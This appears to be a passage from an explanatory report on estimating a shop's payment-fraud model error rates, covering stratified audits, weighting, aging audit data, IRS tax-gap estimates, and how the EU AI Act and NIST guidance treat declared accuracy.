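A purely random sample gives little information about small groups. Of 1,000 payments sampled from the low band, only about 11 would be for gift cards, which lose the shop $9 each on average, compared with 10 cents for ordinary goods. The shop can audit a larger share of gift-card orders and correct for this by weighting. If it audits 500 of the 1,000 gift-card orders and 500 of the 89,000 other orders, each audited gift-card order counts as 2 payments and each of the others as 178.

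The table compares three ways to spend 1,000 audits. The typical error is the standard error of the estimated fraud rate, in percentage points.

| Gift-card orders audited | Other orders audited | Typical error, whole low band | Typical error, gift cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 989 | 0.10 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.7 |

Auditing 100 gift-card orders improves the estimates for both gift cards and the whole band. Auditing 500 makes the gift-card estimate much more precise, while the estimate for the whole band is about as good as in the random sample. But it leaves only 500 audits for ordinary goods. If those found no fraud, the shop could conclude only that the fraud rate for ordinary goods was below 0.6%. If they found one fraud, the estimated total for the band would rise from about 45 frauds to about 223.

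The weights work only if every payment has some chance of an audit. If the shop stopped auditing orders below $20, no weight could make up for the missing orders, and thieves who noticed could switch to orders of that size.

The IRS now makes a similar tradeoff. In its 2021 sample, it drew 1,500 returns from the whole population and selected another 2,500 because an audit seemed likely to change the tax a lot. One drawback is less detail about other kinds of returns. According to GAO, the older samples included more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for lower-paid workers, while the new ones have fewer than 500.

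Extra audits of gift cards help only if the shop already suspects gift cards. The shop could run the test by Feng and colleagues on its audit results to look for a group that nobody has thought of. The point where the running total of errors peaks roughly indicates the group's size. With one fraud in 1,000 audits, the test would have almost no information to use, so the shop would need to combine many months of results.

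### Why an audit result ages

An audit describes the cases that arrived during it. If the shop audits 1,000 payments in January and thieves discover the delivery-address trick in February, the January result is still correct but no longer describes the payments the shop receives.

Spreading the audits out helps. With 33 audits a day, the shop would take 17 days on average to find five frauds after the attack began. By then, the thieves would have moved about 400 frauds into the low band. Chargebacks would reveal this attack sooner. By the end of the first week, five or six would have arrived from that week's low-band payments, instead of the usual one or none. Audits are more useful for fraud that victims don't notice or report.

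Tax audits take much longer. In October 2022, the IRS published its estimate of the total tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time, for 2014 to 2016. It then projected a gap of $688 billion for 2021, generally assuming that people complied as they had in the earlier period. The projection would not have included any new way of hiding income that spread after 2016. In September 2026, Bell reported in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* that the agency had postponed its next figure.

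Staff cuts may make tax data go out of date faster. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), IRS officials say that fewer enforcement staff will mean fewer audits, and that the agency may then lack the audit outcomes it needs to retrain its models when new tax laws change how people behave.

### Four figures for one shop

The shop now has several fraud rates for the same model. A table that lists each rate with its assumption keeps readers from taking a rate for ordinary traffic as a promise about attacks. The third row uses a selection limit of 1.1%, which is gift cards' share of the low band.

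| Evidence | Fraud rate at a score of 0.1% | Miss rate | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural traffic | 0.1% | 9% | New payments resemble the ones measured, and nearly all frauds come to light |
| After the parcel thieves respond | 0.89% | 82% | Thieves use this tactic on this scale |
| Worst case for a 1.1% selection limit | 4.5%, and at most 9% | 35% if gift-card orders rise tenfold | No sender can single out a smaller share, and nobody creates new frauds |
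| Test by attackers | None | 15% (30 of 200 orders) | Real thieves have no more skill or time than five testers with 40 hours each |

The first figure comes from 90 frauds among 90,000 payments, so the true rate could reasonably be from 0.08% to 0.12%. The shop can use the figure to budget for a normal month, as long as nobody was already exploiting the score when the shop collected the data.

The shop should state whether the second figure comes from a real attack or a forecast. A forecast also depends on an estimate of what intercepting a parcel costs the thieves.

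The worst-case rates apply to the payments that a sender picks out, not to the whole low band. The 4.5% rate depends on the sender seeing only what the shop records, while the 9% rate (the v/α bound) does not. The shop should add a limit on new frauds if it can justify one.

The attacker test doesn't give a band error rate because the testers sent only fraudulent orders. With 200 orders, sampling error alone means the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 21%. The range should be wider because five people placed all the orders and probably repeated some tricks.

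The shop should report the band error rate and the miss rate together, partly because the miss rate is much harder to measure. Suppose 1,000 audits of the low band find one fraud, and the shop knows of 900 frauds in the high band. That audit result is consistent with anywhere from 2 to 500 frauds in the whole low band. The band error rate is at most 0.6%, but the miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 36%. If the shop declined its high-scored payments without checking any, it would not know how many were fraudulent and could not calculate a miss rate.

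Each row also needs the dates of the data, the number of cases behind it and the share of frauds the shop's checks can recognize. Without that share, a shop with careless staff would report less fraud than one with careful staff.

### What EU law and US guidance require

The EU's AI Act has a rule on stated accuracy, but it would not apply to the shop. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, and their providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. High-risk uses include judging individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The rule therefore covers a bank's credit score but not a payment fraud score, which faces more determined adversaries.

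A lender could comply with the declaration rule by reporting an AUC from last year's accepted applicants, since Article 15 does not specify which measures to use or on which stream of cases. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. A lender that buys applications from brokers can foresee that the brokers may learn which applicants it underprices, so the instructions would be a natural place for the second and third rows of the table.

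Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be able to resist outsiders who exploit the systems' weaknesses to change their outputs or performance, including through inputs designed to make a model err. This requirement fits feature manipulation well but case selection less well, because a broker who sends real applicants with accurate records has not tampered with anything. Regulators could still treat the broker's choices as exploiting a weakness, but the wording is ambiguous.

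These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends reporting accuracy together with details of the test method, and using realistic test data that represent the conditions in which people will use the system. It also asks organizations to document how far their results generalize and any risks they cannot measure.

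NIST's advice on unmeasured risks is the most useful for selective labels, because it gives a lender a reason to state that it has no outcomes for the people it rejected. But NIST's phrase "conditions of expected use" could mean ordinary customers alone, or customers and thieves together. A shop that tested only on ordinary customers could say it had followed the advice while reporting only the first row of the table.
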